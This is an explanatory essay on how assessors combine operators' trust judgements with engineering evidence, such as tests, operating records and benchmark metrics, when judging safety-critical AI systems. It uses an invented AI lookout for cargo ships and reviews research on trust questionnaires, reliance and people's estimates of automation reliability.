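# Human judgements of AI reliability and engineering evidence in the assessment of safety-critical systems

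## What is being judged, by whom, and against what evidence

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people, or badly damage property or the environment. Flight controls, reactor protection systems and railway signals have long been examples, and AI systems now do comparable work, such as driving cars on public roads. Before such a system goes into service, a regulator, an insurer, the company that will run it, or sometimes all of them must decide whether it is good enough. They can draw on the opinions of the operators who work beside it, the experts who study it and the members of the public it could hurt, as well as on engineers' test results, operating records and analyses of the design. The opinions and the engineering evidence can disagree, and an assessor who wants to use both must first know what each is about.

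In an invented example, a shipping line wants to fit an AI lookout on the bridges of its cargo ships. The lookout monitors camera and radar feeds and sounds an alert when another vessel, a buoy or a drifting container lies in the ship's path. It must miss no more than 1 hazard in 10,000 encounters, which is also an invented figure.

### Failure, reliability and safety

A failure is an event in which the system does not meet its requirements, under a definition that the assessors fix before testing starts. For the lookout, they might define an encounter as any object that will pass within half a nautical mile of the ship unless someone changes course, and a miss as an encounter with no alert at least six minutes before the closest approach. At a closing speed of 20 knots, six minutes is two nautical miles. The number of misses depends on these details. If the alert had to come at least ten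 minutes before the closest approach, the same recordings would contain more misses. A half-sunken container that no camera could detect at two nautical miles counts as a miss unless the stated conditions exclude it.

Fixing the definition of failure early stops anyone from reclassifying an awkward result later, but it can also leave some failures unrecorded. Avizienis, Laprie and Randell, in *Dependability and its Threats*, say that a service can fail either because the system departs from its specification or because the specification did not adequately describe the system's function. A test log records only the first kind of failure. If nobody thought of fishing nets when writing the requirement, the ship can run over them repeatedly without the log showing a failure.

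Reliability is the probability that a system performs its required function for a stated period or number of uses under stated conditions. The International Electrotechnical Commission, in its notes to Electropedia's *reliability* entry, says the units (hours, cycles, distance) should always be stated, and includes mode of operation, stress, environment and maintenance among the conditions. The failure rate is the probability of failure per use, per hour or per mile, and the required bound is the highest failure rate the assessment allows. For the lookout, the bound is 1 in 10,000 per encounter. If its failure rate equals the bound and encounters are independent, its reliability over 1,000 encounters is 0.9999^1,000, or about 90%.

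A count of misses alone does not give either figure. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) illustrates this with Californian road tests of self-driving cars. Ranking the manufacturers by number of disengagements (exits from autonomous mode) gives a different order from ranking them by disengagements per mile.

Safety is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft standards, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context "based on the current values of society". Calling a system safe therefore involves a value judgement, whereas, once the requirement is fixed, calling it 90% reliable over 1,000 encounters is only a claim about frequencies.

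A reliable system can be unsafe. *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* (Leveson, 2003) describes an accident at a batch chemical reactor in England. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and of cooling water to its condenser. The programmers had instructions to make the computer leave every control as it was and sound an alarm if any fault occurred in the plant. When a sensor signalled low oil in a gearbox, the computer did as programmed. It happened to have just added catalyst and had only started to increase the cooling water. The water stayed at a low rate, so the reactor overheated and released its contents through the relief valve into the atmosphere, although no component had failed.

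An unreliable system can also be safe. Suppose the lookout goes blank three times a voyage, but each time it sounds an alarm and a sailor takes over the watch. The ship may be no worse off than before. This depends on having a fallback. Leveson notes that a nuclear plant can rely on shutting down as a primary safety measure, while an aircraft in flight often cannot.

Reliability and safety are closer for a device whose only job is safety, as Leveson acknowledges in a 2020 column for Communications of the ACM, but they are still distinct. An automated lookout that sounds an alert every thirty seconds never misses a hazard, so it meets the required bound on missed hazards. However, the crew will mute it within a week because of the constant alerts.

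Leveson goes further in that column and argues that engineers should stop basing their confidence on probabilistic estimates of safety, because in almost every accident she has studied, the system's risk assessment had ruled the accident out. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because she drew her cases from accident reports, and even an accurate estimate of one in a million will seem wrong in a report on the one accident that happened. A fair judgement of the estimates would require the accident rate across all systems that had such assessments. The reactor is a better argument because we can trace how its correct parts combined into a dangerous whole.

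### Estimates, attitudes and value judgements

A ship's officer who is asked whether an automated lookout is safe could mean several things by the answer. ISO/IEC warns that the public often understands "safe" as protection from all hazards, which no product offers. Even officers who know better may be judging the machine, describing their own feelings, or saying what risks people should have to run.

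"It misses about 1 in 1,000" is an estimate of fact, and it is right or wrong depending on how often the lookout misses hazards in the stated conditions. A single event rarely shows which, because even if the estimate is correct, there is roughly a 10% chance of at least one miss in the first 100 encounters. Enough encounters would show whether the estimate is right. According to *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts* (Hanea, Hemming and Nane, 2021), any structured procedure for collecting expert estimates must ask questions whose answers somebody could check, at least hypothetically.

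"I trust it" is a report of attitude, and it is true if the officer does trust the lookout. A thousand misses in the test log would make that trust unwarranted, but they would not make the report false. The report can be false if the officer is being polite to an interviewer or has misjudged their own state of mind. An officer can also profess trust and still check every quiet stretch of sea through binoculars, so trust questionnaires and records of behaviour need separate columns.

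"1 in 10,000 is acceptable" is a value judgement that no test result could establish. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) calls such questions "trans-scientific", a term from Alvin Weinberg, a former head of Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Engineers can inform the answer but cannot supply it. The judgement is still open to criticism, because it may conflict with the risks that the same person accepts elsewhere, come from someone who bears none of the danger, or rest on a factual mistake. At the required bound, a ship that meets 2,000 hazards a year would have one miss every five years, which sounds tolerable, but a fleet of 500 such ships would have 100 misses a year. A person who accepted the bound based on the figure for one ship, but objects on hearing the figure for the fleet, had not understood what they were accepting.

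In practice, the kinds of statement overlap. Hanea and colleagues want facts and values kept apart as far as possible, but admit that scientific judgement itself involves values. For example, the six-minute deadline reflects someone's decision about how much time an officer ought to have, even though it looks like a technical parameter.

### What each group can know, and what it wants

Operators see the lookout in real weather with real crews and notice things that no test plan contains, but each sees only a small part of its operation. An officer with 2,000 encounters a year would wait five years, on average, for a single miss from a lookout that only just met the bound, and could hardly tell it from one ten times better. A miss that ends harmlessly may go unnoticed. Operators want the lookout to work because they are on the ship, but they also have jobs and reputations to protect. Leveson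 recalls that the US Air Force lost 7,715 aircraft between 1952 and 1966 and that pilots took the blame for most of the accidents, which gives operators who know that history a reason to record the machine's faults.

Developers know a system's design, training data, weak spots and failed versions, but they also want it approved on schedule. Dulac and colleagues report that before the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, NASA gave its shuttle employees screensavers that counted down to a space station launch, while managers continued to say that safety came first. One crude way to correct a developer's incentives is to expose the developer to the danger. Leveson quotes a former president of DuPont who traced the company's safety programme to a French law that made explosives manufacturers live on the premises with their families.

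Independent experts can compare the lookout with similar systems and have less stake in its approval, though some depend on the industry for future contracts. Their standing is a poor guide to their accuracy, since research cited by Hanea and colleagues found no correlation between credentials or peer recommendation and the quality of people's judgements about uncertain facts. Hanea and colleagues also insist that expert judgement should not replace data that could be collected.

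Regulators see applications and incident reports from a whole industry, and they can demand documents that nobody else can read. They want to avoid a disaster while they are in charge, and they have past approvals to defend. Leveson reprints an account of a US aviation administrator who, after a DC-10 crashed near Paris, had to explain how he could still consider the aircraft's baggage door safe. He replied, apparently in earnest, "Of course it is safe, we certified it."

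The exposed public here means fishing crews, ferry passengers and people who live on the coast. They seldom have any basis for estimating a failure rate, but they know what they stand to lose, and some know local facts that matter, such as where small unlit boats gather at night. Average figures can hide such facts; Leveson's example is that bird strikes threaten aircraft far more at Midway Island than at most other places. The public may also bear the harm without sharing in the savings, which gives it a strong claim to be heard on what is acceptable, but no special authority on how often the lookout misses something.

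### Engineering evidence

Against all these opinions an assessor can set five main kinds of engineering evidence.

- Tests: engineers run the system on cases with known answers, under controlled conditions, and count the failures.
- Simulation: engineers run it in a modelled environment, where they can stage rare and dangerous encounters but depend on the model's assumptions.
- Operating records: the operator logs what the system did in service, including how many encounters there were as well as how many misses.
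- Design analysis: engineers work out from the design how its parts could cause harm, by failing or by interacting as they did in the reactor.
- Verification of simpler safety subsystems: engineers check exhaustively, or prove mathematically, the behaviour of a small backup such as a radar alarm with a fixed distance threshold, which they could not do for the AI itself.

None of these solves the requirement problem. Testing checks software against its requirements but doesn't show whether the requirements were any good, and simulation, as Leveson points out, covers only the situations that somebody thought of. Pan and colleagues also treat the evidence as valid only while the system and its conditions stay materially unchanged, so engineers have to repeat any tests affected by a new version of the lookout's model.

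### Why benchmark accuracy is not a reliability claim

Suppose the developer reports 99.99% accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of test cases with known answers. That error rate, 1 in 10,000, matches the required bound. But some of the errors may be false alarms instead of misses, and the mix of cases may not resemble conditions at sea. A lookout that never misses a hazard in clear weather but misses 1 in 1,000 in fog would miss 1 in 10,000 on a benchmark with fog in a tenth of the cases. On a route where half the encounters happen in fog, the same lookout would miss 1 in 2,000, five times the bound.

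*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) splits the reliability of AI agents into four dimensions with twelve metrics, drawing on practice in aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries. AI agents are programs built on language models that carry out tasks with tools such as web browsers and databases. The last column of the table below applies each dimension to the invented lookout.

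| Dimension | What the metrics cover | The question for the lookout |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, the same kinds of action, the same order of actions and the same cost | Does one recorded encounter trigger an alert on every replay? |
| Robustness | How accuracy holds up under tool faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions | What happens with salt on the lens or a lost radar feed? |
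| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches success rates, whether it separates successes from failures, and a score that combines both | Does its confidence drop when it is likely to miss something? |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks set rules, and how severe the breaches are | Does it miss driftwood, or ferries? |

Two agents with equal accuracy can differ on every row. To measure outcome consistency, the team runs each task several times, takes the success rate *p* for that task, computes (2*p* − 1)², and averages over tasks. An agent that always succeeds on 60% of tasks and always fails on the rest scores 1. An agent that succeeds on three runs out of five on every task has the same 60% accuracy but scores 0.04. Users can exclude the tasks the first agent fails, but they can't predict when the second will fail. Agents with equal accuracy can also differ in how severe their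 failures are. Of two file-management agents that both get 80% of tasks right, one misnames folders when it fails and the other permanently deletes documents.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks, one of 165 general-assistant tasks and one of 26 airline customer-service tasks. They ran every task five times, reworded the instructions, injected faults and asked each agent afterwards how confident it was. Over the 24 months, accuracy rose substantially but overall reliability rose only a little, with moderate gains on the customer-service tasks and hardly any on the general-assistant tasks. Calibration and rule-following improved noticeably, but outcome consistency stayed low. Many agents handled tool faults well but performed worse when the instructions were reworded.

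The exact scores deserve some caution because they come from two benchmarks, each run with one software set-up, and a language model judged rule violations. The answer keys can also be wrong. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the original 50 tasks in the airline set. When the team removed those tasks, the agents appeared better calibrated, because an agent that confidently solves a task but is marked wrong by a faulty key looks overconfident.

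The overall score deliberately excludes safety, which the team treats as a separate hard constraint. They compute safety as 1 minus the product of a violation's probability and its expected severity, where the worst severity is 1. An agent that does the gravest harm one time in 100 and behaves well the rest of the time would therefore score 0.99, and averaging that score with the other dimensions would obscure the harm.

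Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that even the full set of twelve metrics does not yield a failure rate. A probability of failure-free operation requires a definition of failure, an operational profile (how often each kind of demand comes up) and a bounded set of operating conditions. They argue that nobody has yet settled any of these for general-purpose agents, because an agent may encounter any web page or instruction. The lookout has a narrower job. Its assessors can define a miss, survey the fog and traffic on the route, and exclude ice if they have no data on it. They then have a number to compare with 1 in 10,000.

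## How operators' judgements are collected

Suppose the shipping line runs a six-month trial in which forty officers stand watches beside the lookout. The assessors can give the officers a trust questionnaire, which produces a score on a scale, or ask each officer for a number, which can be a count of expected misses. They can also log how the officers respond to the lookout's alerts, which gives the percentage accepted, or interview the officers and watch them work, which produces notes. Only the count of expected misses can be compared directly with 1 in 10,000, but the other results help with questions that the count cannot settle.

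### Trust questionnaires

*Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998), a report for the US Air Force, proposed the questionnaire that researchers use most often to measure trust in AI. Most users cite the 2000 journal version. The questionnaire has 12 statements, which respondents rate from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system". The other seven include "I am confident in the system" and "The system is reliable". To get a single score, researchers reverse the five distrust ratings, so that a 2 becomes a 6, and average all 12.

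The team developed the scale without having anyone operate a machine. Seven graduate students of linguistics or English helped choose words connected with trust, 120 students rated how closely 96 words related to trust or distrust, and another 30 students judged the similarity of 30 words, pair by pair. The team then grouped similar words and wrote a statement for each group. "The system is reliable" stands for a group that includes "reliability" and "honesty", but also "friendship" and "love", so a rating of 6 for that statement is not an estimate of how often a lookout misses buoys.

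The students gave low distrust ratings to words they rated high for trust, with a correlation of about −0.95, where −1 is perfect opposition. Jian and colleagues concluded that trust and distrust are opposite ends of one scale. But that correlation is between the meanings of words, and a person can both trust and distrust the same machine. With a single score, two officers with very different views can both appear lukewarm. One who barely knows the lookout might mark 2 on every line and score 3.7. Another, who finds it excellent in clear weather but useless in fog, might mark 6 on every line and score 4.3.

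Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested the scale on 1,485 US residents. Each watched two videos, one of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car, with one AI working well and the other failing. The failing chatbot said that the sky was brown, and the failing car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian at a crossing. The team then examined the scale's factor structure, meaning how many separate things its items measure, judging by which answers rise and fall together. A single factor fitted the answers badly. Two factors, trust and distrust, fitted better but still missed one of the team's criteria. The trust and distrust scores had a correlation of −0.70. The team recommends averaging the trust and distrust items separately, without reverse-scoring any.

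They admit that the negative items may cluster together only because people sometimes skip or misread negative statements. Separate scores are still better, because anyone who prefers a single score can combine them later.

A questionnaire also needs validity, meaning that its scores reflect what it is supposed to measure. Trust scores averaged 4.57 for the working chatbot and 2.00 for the failing one, and 4.10 and 2.06 for the corresponding cars, so the scale detects gross incompetence. These results are not evidence that it could distinguish a lookout that misses 1 hazard in 1,000 from one that misses 1 in 10,000.

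The later Trust in Automation scale, which Körber published in 2019, has 19 statements under six headings: competence, predictability, familiarity, the developers' intentions, the respondent's general readiness to trust machines, and trust itself. *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025), an entry in the HRI Scale Database, a catalogue of questionnaires about human-robot interaction, lists them all. "A system malfunction is likely" is a rough estimate of fact, and the researcher reverses its score before averaging. "I trust the system" is an attitude, and "The developers take my well-being seriously" is a judgement of other people. One average over all 19 would mix these kinds of response, so each heading should have its own score. The database's reviewers gave Körber's scale 62% for its development. The Jian scale gets 46% in the database's *Trust in Automation* (2025), partly because its paper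 never defines trust.

### TOAST, a questionnaire for operational testing

The Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit body that does research for the US government, developed a shorter questionnaire, the Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST). Its sponsor was the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing, in which military users try out equipment in realistic conditions. Respondents rate nine statements on a scale from 1 to 7. Four concern the respondent's understanding of what the system should do, how it carries out tasks, what it can do and what its limits are. Five concern performance: whether the system helps respondents reach their goals, performs consistently, performs as it should, rarely surprises them, and gives information they feel comfortable relying on. An officer who averages 6 for understanding and 3 for performance reports understanding the lookout well but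 rates its performance low.

Wojton, Porter and colleagues validated TOAST in 2020 with one military-affiliated sample and one civilian sample. In both, the answers grouped into the two intended factors, and TOAST scores predicted scores on related psychological measures. The validation did not establish whether people with high scores would also rely on a machine when they had something to lose.

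Porter and Fealing (2022), in *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems*, tested this on 294 people recruited online. They sorted pictures of live cartridges and empty casings, and could leave the choice to an automated aid called Helper. Helper was right 90% of the time for half of the participants and 60% for the rest. After the first round, TOAST scores had fallen among people with the 60% Helper and held steady among those with the 90% Helper, as they should if the scale is valid.

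In the final round, participants chose whether to sort each block of four objects themselves or hand it to Helper, with a penalty of between 1 and 100 points for each error. Higher penalties led more of them to sort by hand, but how sharply people reacted to rising penalties did not correlate with their final TOAST scores (r = −0.03). The result is narrow because the study used this reaction as its measure of reliance, rather than how often each person used Helper. Even so, it does not support the advice Porter and Fealing had published three months earlier, to use TOAST for any person and any system, including to predict when operators will misuse automation or leave it unused. In a driving simulator, however, scores on Körber's scale did predict how far drivers relied on the automation. Because the evidence is mixed, an assessor who needs to know about reliance should measure it directly.

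### Seafarers rate a collision-avoidance assistant

*Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (Jirak et al., 2026) reports an online survey of people much like the lookout's future users. The researchers invited students and alumni of the Antwerp Maritime Academy to take part between December 2025 and April 2026. Of the 166 people who opened the survey, 66 finished it, and about half of those were captains or officers of the watch. Participants saw still images of an electronic chart and a vessel-tracking display, first for a simple encounter and then for crowded water with four more vessels, a fishing boat and a buoy. They described what they would do, then saw the same situation with a simulated assistant's recommendation.

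After each scenario, the seafarers filled in the Jian questionnaire, shortened to 11 items on a five-point scale. The study calls it "TiA", which is also the usual abbreviation for Körber's scale, so a score reported as "TiA" could come from either. The median answer was 2 (mild disagreement) on statements expressing distrust of the assistant and 3 (neutral) on statements expressing trust. Trust was about the same in both scenarios and did not differ significantly by age or sea experience, though with only 66 people in five age groups, the study could have missed a sizeable difference.

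The assistant's recommendation was always correct, so the survey could not show whether trust would fall after a mistake. It also showed little about reliance, because although respondents mostly denied changing their plans after seeing the assistant, most had already chosen the right action and so had little reason to change. Jirak and colleagues acknowledge the high drop-out, some inconsistent answers and the limits of still images. Their account of the scoring is also confusing, because they report reversing items 6 to 11 so that high scores mean trust, but those are the positively worded ones. The medians for individual statements are therefore safer to use than any total.

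### Asking for a number

Suppose the forty officers fill in the Jian questionnaire and their trust score averages 5.8 out of 7. Dividing by 7 converts this to 83%, while measuring from the bottom of the scale, which is 1, gives 80%, but neither percentage is an estimate of reliability. A lookout that caught 80% of hazards would miss 2,000 in 10,000, and the officers who marked "I am confident in the system" with a 6 did not mean that they expected this miss rate.

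No formula could convert a mark between "not at all" and "extremely" into a number of misses, because the marks don't correspond to particular numbers. The viewers in the experiment by Scharowski and colleagues gave 4.57 to a chatbot that made no errors. In the experiment by Porter and Fealing, every group's average TOAST score lay between about 4.5 and 5.9, although one Helper failed four times as often as the other. The 5.8 can still be compared with other scores from the same officers. If they average 4.9 after a software update, their attitude has changed and the assessors should find out why.

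Suppose the assessors ask an officer, "How many hazards will the lookout miss in the next 1,000 encounters?" An answer of "three" implies a failure rate 30 times the required bound. At that rate, the chance of no misses in 1,000 encounters would be only about 5%, so that result would be good evidence that the officer was too pessimistic.

An answer of "none" is less informative. A lookout that missed ten times as often as the bound allows would still get through 1,000 encounters without a miss 37% of the time, compared with 90% for one that just met the bound. Asking about more encounters helps. The bound allows an average of 10 misses in 100,000 encounters, and a fleet of 500 ships with 2,000 encounters each per year would have that many encounters in about five weeks.

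The officers need the assessors' definition of a miss, including the six-minute deadline, or each will forecast something different. Someone else must then count the misses from the radar and camera recordings, because an officer who relies on the lookout system may overlook the same hazards that it does. The officers may forecast poorly, but comparing their forecasts with the count will reveal their errors.

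In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) had people mark a point on a slider between "I don't trust it at all" and "I trust it completely", then converted its position to a score out of 100. The score is a rating of trust rather than an estimate of reliability, so someone who scores 85 has not claimed that the machine is right 85% of the time.

### Recording what operators do

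Reliance is behaviour, so an assessor can observe it without asking anyone's opinion. In an experiment by Yang and colleagues, for example, participants picked which of two pictures they had seen before, received a recommendation from an automated aid, and then picked again. Participants relied on the aid if they switched when it recommended the other picture, so the share of these cases that end in a switch is a simple measure of reliance.

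On the ship, a month's log might contain 200 alerts, of which officers accepted 150 (75%) without looking further, checked 40 (20%) against the radar or through binoculars, and overrode 10 (5%) by silencing them. However, the AI lookout raises no alert when it misses something, so the log omits the most dangerous form of reliance, in which officers stop watching the sea because there have been no alerts. The assessors would also have to sample periods without alerts and record how often the officer looked at the radar or out of the window.

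These figures show how crews use the lookout, and so how likely someone is to catch a miss, but they do not give its failure rate. A high acceptance rate might come from trust, tiredness or company orders. Porter and Fealing note that people may rely on a system because they are bored or because the task is too strenuous to do alone. Whether the 10 overrides were mistakes depends on whether there was something in the water.

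*CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) describes a chatbot test platform that combines users' behaviour with their stated trust. The platform records whether a user accepts each output and how the user rates the system, then merges the two into one trust score, with about 85% of the weight on behaviour. It gives a warning if that score differs too much from an estimate of the system's trustworthiness. But that estimate depends on an observer's ratings of how serious each good or bad event is, so the platform compares one set of judgements with another. For the lookout, the assessors could instead compare acceptance with the recorded misses.

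### Watching and interviewing at work

Researchers in Britain watched railway signallers to see whether their stated trust matched their behaviour. The signallers supervised Automated Route Setting (ARS), software that sets routes for trains, and could intervene when they disagreed with it. In each 90-minute session, an observer noted every five seconds whether the signaller was monitoring, intervening, planning, communicating or doing something unrelated, such as reading a newspaper. Afterwards the signaller rated 19 statements, including "I trust ARS". The study covered 21 signallers in 24 sessions, at eight workstations in four signalling centres.

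Signallers spent between 1% and 19% of a session intervening and between 16% and 73% monitoring. The researchers compared signallers who worked at the same workstation. Those who intervened least were more likely to say that they trusted the software, could rely on it and understood why it made its decisions. Those who monitored most and those who monitored least did not differ significantly on any statement. Stated trust therefore gave some indication of who would intervene but none of who would monitor. This matters on the ship, where an operator would need to be monitoring to catch a miss.

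These comparisons included only 19 signallers. The researchers tested 19 statements against three kinds of activity and found nine differences at the 5% threshold, where about three would be expected by chance. One signaller, observed twice at the same workstation on days without problems, intervened much more in one session than in the other, so a single shift is a poor guide to a person's habits.

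Assessors need interviews to learn why people act as they do, because observation seldom shows this. The seafarers who answered open questions for Jirak and colleagues worried about faulty sensors, false GPS signals, several encounters in a row, and junior officers who would never learn to judge traffic for themselves. Such answers can give test engineers new conditions to try, but they do not show how often problems occur. If 8 of the 40 officers mention fog, that does not mean 20% of misses happen in fog. The most useful interview questions are about a particular event, including its date, position and weather, so that engineers can find the recording.

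### What distorts the answers

The wording of a questionnaire can bias operators' scores. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019), in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?*, found evidence that the original Jian scale is skewed towards positive ratings, and counted at least 100 reports that had used it unaltered. The name given to a system may also affect its scores. Jirak and colleagues called their AI a "maritime assistant", partly to avoid putting respondents off. This may have been sensible, but their scores might not apply to a product sold as an "AI lookout".

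Ratings also depend on when they are collected, especially just after a failure. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, 75 participants rated their trust in an aid after each of 40 trials. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. Its failures moved trust more than its successes did, and trust fell further if the participant's final answer was also wrong. Suppose the lookout misses two identical buoys, and one miss ends in a scrape while the other causes no harm. Both misses count equally towards the failure rate, but an officer's rating will probably drop more after the scrape. How people use a machine can also change their ratings. The people with the 90% Helper gave lower TOAST scores after the round with blocks and penalties, although its accuracy had not changed. Assessors should therefore fix survey dates in advance and record any recent incident beside each answer.

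Fear of blame could bias answers in either direction. An officer might not report that the lookout missed a buoy, for fear of having to explain why nobody on the bridge saw it either. After a collision, the same officer has good reason to blame the lookout. Employers can add to the pressure, particularly if they have already paid for the system and the questionnaire comes from the manager who decides on promotions. Anonymous answers, which Jirak and colleagues used, make it easier to be candid but prevent anyone from matching an officer's answers to the ship's logs. An outside body could hold the list that links names to codes and give the company only group results, although on a ship with three watch officers even a group result may identify someone.

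### Questions for the lookout's officers

The set below keeps estimates, attitudes and value judgements apart. Officers give their estimates before anyone tells them the required bound, so that they do not simply repeat it. The questionnaire statements keep their original wording because even small changes can affect validity. The assessors never add the three kinds of answer into one total.

| Kind of statement | What the officer is asked | What the assessors do with the answer |
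|---|---|---|
| Estimate of fact | How many hazards will the lookout miss in the next 1,000 encounters? Give the lowest and highest numbers you would believe, then your best guess. | Compare it with the misses in the recordings |
| Estimate of fact | How many would it miss in 1,000 encounters in fog? | Compare it with the misses recorded in fog |
| Report of an event | When did the lookout last alert late or not at all? Where were you, and what was the weather? | Find the recording and check it |
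| Attitude | The nine TOAST statements, marked from 1 to 7 | Average understanding and performance separately, and compare them with the same officers' earlier scores |
| Attitude | The five distrust statements from the Jian scale, marked from 1 to 7 | Average them without reversing, and ask high scorers for their reasons |
| Value judgement | What is the highest number of misses in 10,000 encounters that you would accept on your own ship, and why? | Record it as a view about acceptable risk |
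| Value judgement | Would you accept the same number if you were in a small boat ahead of the ship? | Ask about the reasons for any difference |

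## How operators' estimates compare with measured reliability

The shipping line would need months of recordings to check its officers' forecasts against the lookout's actual misses. The comparison is much easier in a laboratory, where experimenters decide in advance how often an aid will be wrong. Most participants in these experiments are students or online recruits, and most of the aids are far less reliable than anything a ship would carry. The results are therefore better evidence of how people form estimates than of how accurate any particular officer would be.

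### Tracking a known rate

In *Human Behavioral Response to Fluctuating Automation Reliability*, Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues (2022) had people classify ships with the help of an automated adviser. For each ship, participants used a set of rules to pick one of six types and rated their own confidence. They then saw the adviser's recommendation and accepted or rejected it. After seeing the correct answer, they used a slider from 0 to 100 to estimate the probability that the adviser's next classification would be correct.

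The paper reports two experiments, and the team had run an earlier one with the same task. The three experiments produced usable answers from 240 students at the University of Western Australia. Nobody warned the students when the adviser's reliability changed.

| Experiment | Vessels | True reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier experiment | 120 | 90% or 60% for the first 40 vessels, then 75% for everyone |
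| Repeated switches | 160 | 75% throughout, or switching between 95% and 55% every 40 vessels |
| Temporary drop | 160 | 90% for 40 vessels, then 70%, 50% or 30% for 40, then 90% again |

On average, the students' estimates moved towards the adviser's true reliability but lagged behind it and never fully reached it. After a period of low reliability, students gave lower estimates even when the adviser had become highly reliable again. The adviser's most recent answer also had a large effect on their estimates.

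Researchers later compared eight models of how the students might have learned. The best overall was a version of the delta rule, in which a person moves their estimate part of the way towards each new result, counting a correct answer as 100% and an error as 0%. In this version, the person keeps a slow and a fast running estimate and reports the slow one unless the two differ by more than a threshold, which suggests that something has changed.

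In the group that started with the 90% adviser, the average fitted values were a starting estimate of 78%, a slow rate of 3%, a fast rate of 35% and a threshold of 31 percentage points. With these values, one error would lower the slow estimate to 76% and the fast one to 51%, and the person would report 76%. A second error in a row would lower them to 73% and 33%. The gap would now exceed the threshold, so the person would report 33%. One correct answer would then raise the reported figure to 74%. While the person is reporting the slow estimate, it takes about 23 vessels to move halfway to a new true value.

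Few individuals may behave exactly like this, because the averages hide large differences between people. Among students whose answers clearly fitted one model best, the share who fitted a model with no learning ranged from 7% to 47%, depending on the condition. An average of forty officers' estimates may therefore combine some that follow the lookout's performance with others that have not changed since the first day.

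### Stated figures and experience

An operator can also get an estimate from a manual or a training course. Barg-Walkow and Rogers (2016), in *The Effect of Incorrect Reliability Information on Expectations, Perceptions, and Use*, told participants that an aid was 60%, 75% or 90% reliable when its actual reliability was always 75%. Participants used the aid while doing two tasks at once, over two days in one experiment and four in the other. Their initial expectations matched the figures they were given. After the first day, the estimates of those told 90% no longer differed from the true figure, but those told 60% still underestimated the aid's reliability at the end of both experiments.

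The asymmetry may arise because people notice errors more than successes. Someone who expects 90% reliability sees errors two and a half times as often as expected, while someone who expects 60% has to notice that errors are rarer than expected. Yang and colleagues found that failures change trust more than successes do, which fits this explanation but does not prove it.

The wrong figures made little difference to how people used the aid. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, a paper on underwater mine detection, cites earlier research in which operators who had learned the automation's reliability relied on it more appropriately than those who had no information. Both findings can be true, because having some figure may help even if its exact value has little effect on people's behaviour.

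People may also discount a stated figure from the start. In the temporary-drop experiment, the researchers told students that the adviser had been 90% reliable in the past, but the students' fitted starting estimates were between 77% and 84%. In the repeated-switches experiment, where students had no information about past reliability, the starting estimates were between 67% and 74%.

A stated reliability figure can include failures the operator has never seen, which is its main advantage over experience. But it holds only for the test conditions, which may have included less fog than the North Sea has. The operator's experience comes from the ship and waters where the system is used, but there is much less of it.

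### Judging a language model's answers

The students classifying ships learned after every vessel whether the adviser had been right, but people who consult a language model often have only its answer and explanation to go on. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how well people judge accuracy from these alone. The study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (UC Irvine, 2025).

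In the main comparison, 122 people each read answers to 40 questions and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. They generally overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. Given one correct and one incorrect answer picked at random, they rated the correct one higher only about 59% or 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal probabilities were higher for the correct answer between 75% and 78% of the time, so they contained useful information about accuracy that the explanations did not convey.

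In a second experiment, longer explanations raised people's confidence but did not help them spot errors. Explanations that opened with "I am not sure" lowered their confidence. When the team kept only the cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates became more accurate, but their own answers did not improve.

The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a version of GPT-4o, all now old, and the team chose questions that the models answered correctly only 50% to 63% of the time. The size of the overestimate is therefore weak evidence about current models. The effect of length is more worrying for an assessor, because a developer could raise operators' confidence in a system simply by making its explanations longer.

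Displaying a confidence figure may not bring users' estimates closer to a system's measured reliability. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) gave 5,151 people chatbot answers about gardening, mathematics or medicine, with or without confidence indicators or sources. Both had a small effect on how people saw the chatbot, but the effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was correct. The team also interviewed eight users, who disagreed about what a confidence percentage meant. Some took it as the probability that the answer was right, others as the proportion of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One believed that high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer.

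The percentage can also be wrong. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' confidence exceeds their accuracy on average. If the lookout displayed "97%" beside an alert, its crew would need to know whether that was the chance that the object was real or the share of hazards that the lookout catches. The assessors would need to check the figure against recordings.

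### Decline without warning

Reliability can fall without warning, for example when a lens gets dirty or a software update goes wrong. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, measured how large a decline must be before people report it. Sixty participants used an automated aid to look for scratches in pictures of smartphone screens. They first learned the aid's normal performance, usually over 60 screens. For the next 100, they checked each of its outputs and pressed a "Failure" button if they thought its reliability had dropped permanently.

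The aid started at 75% or 90% and then lost 0, 5 or 10 percentage points. The team calculated the loss at which half of participants would have pressed the button. After 100 screens, it was 2.5 points for the aid that started at 75% and 4.6 points for the one at 90%. After 20 screens, the losses were 18 and 16 points, but these are extrapolations because no aid lost more than 10.

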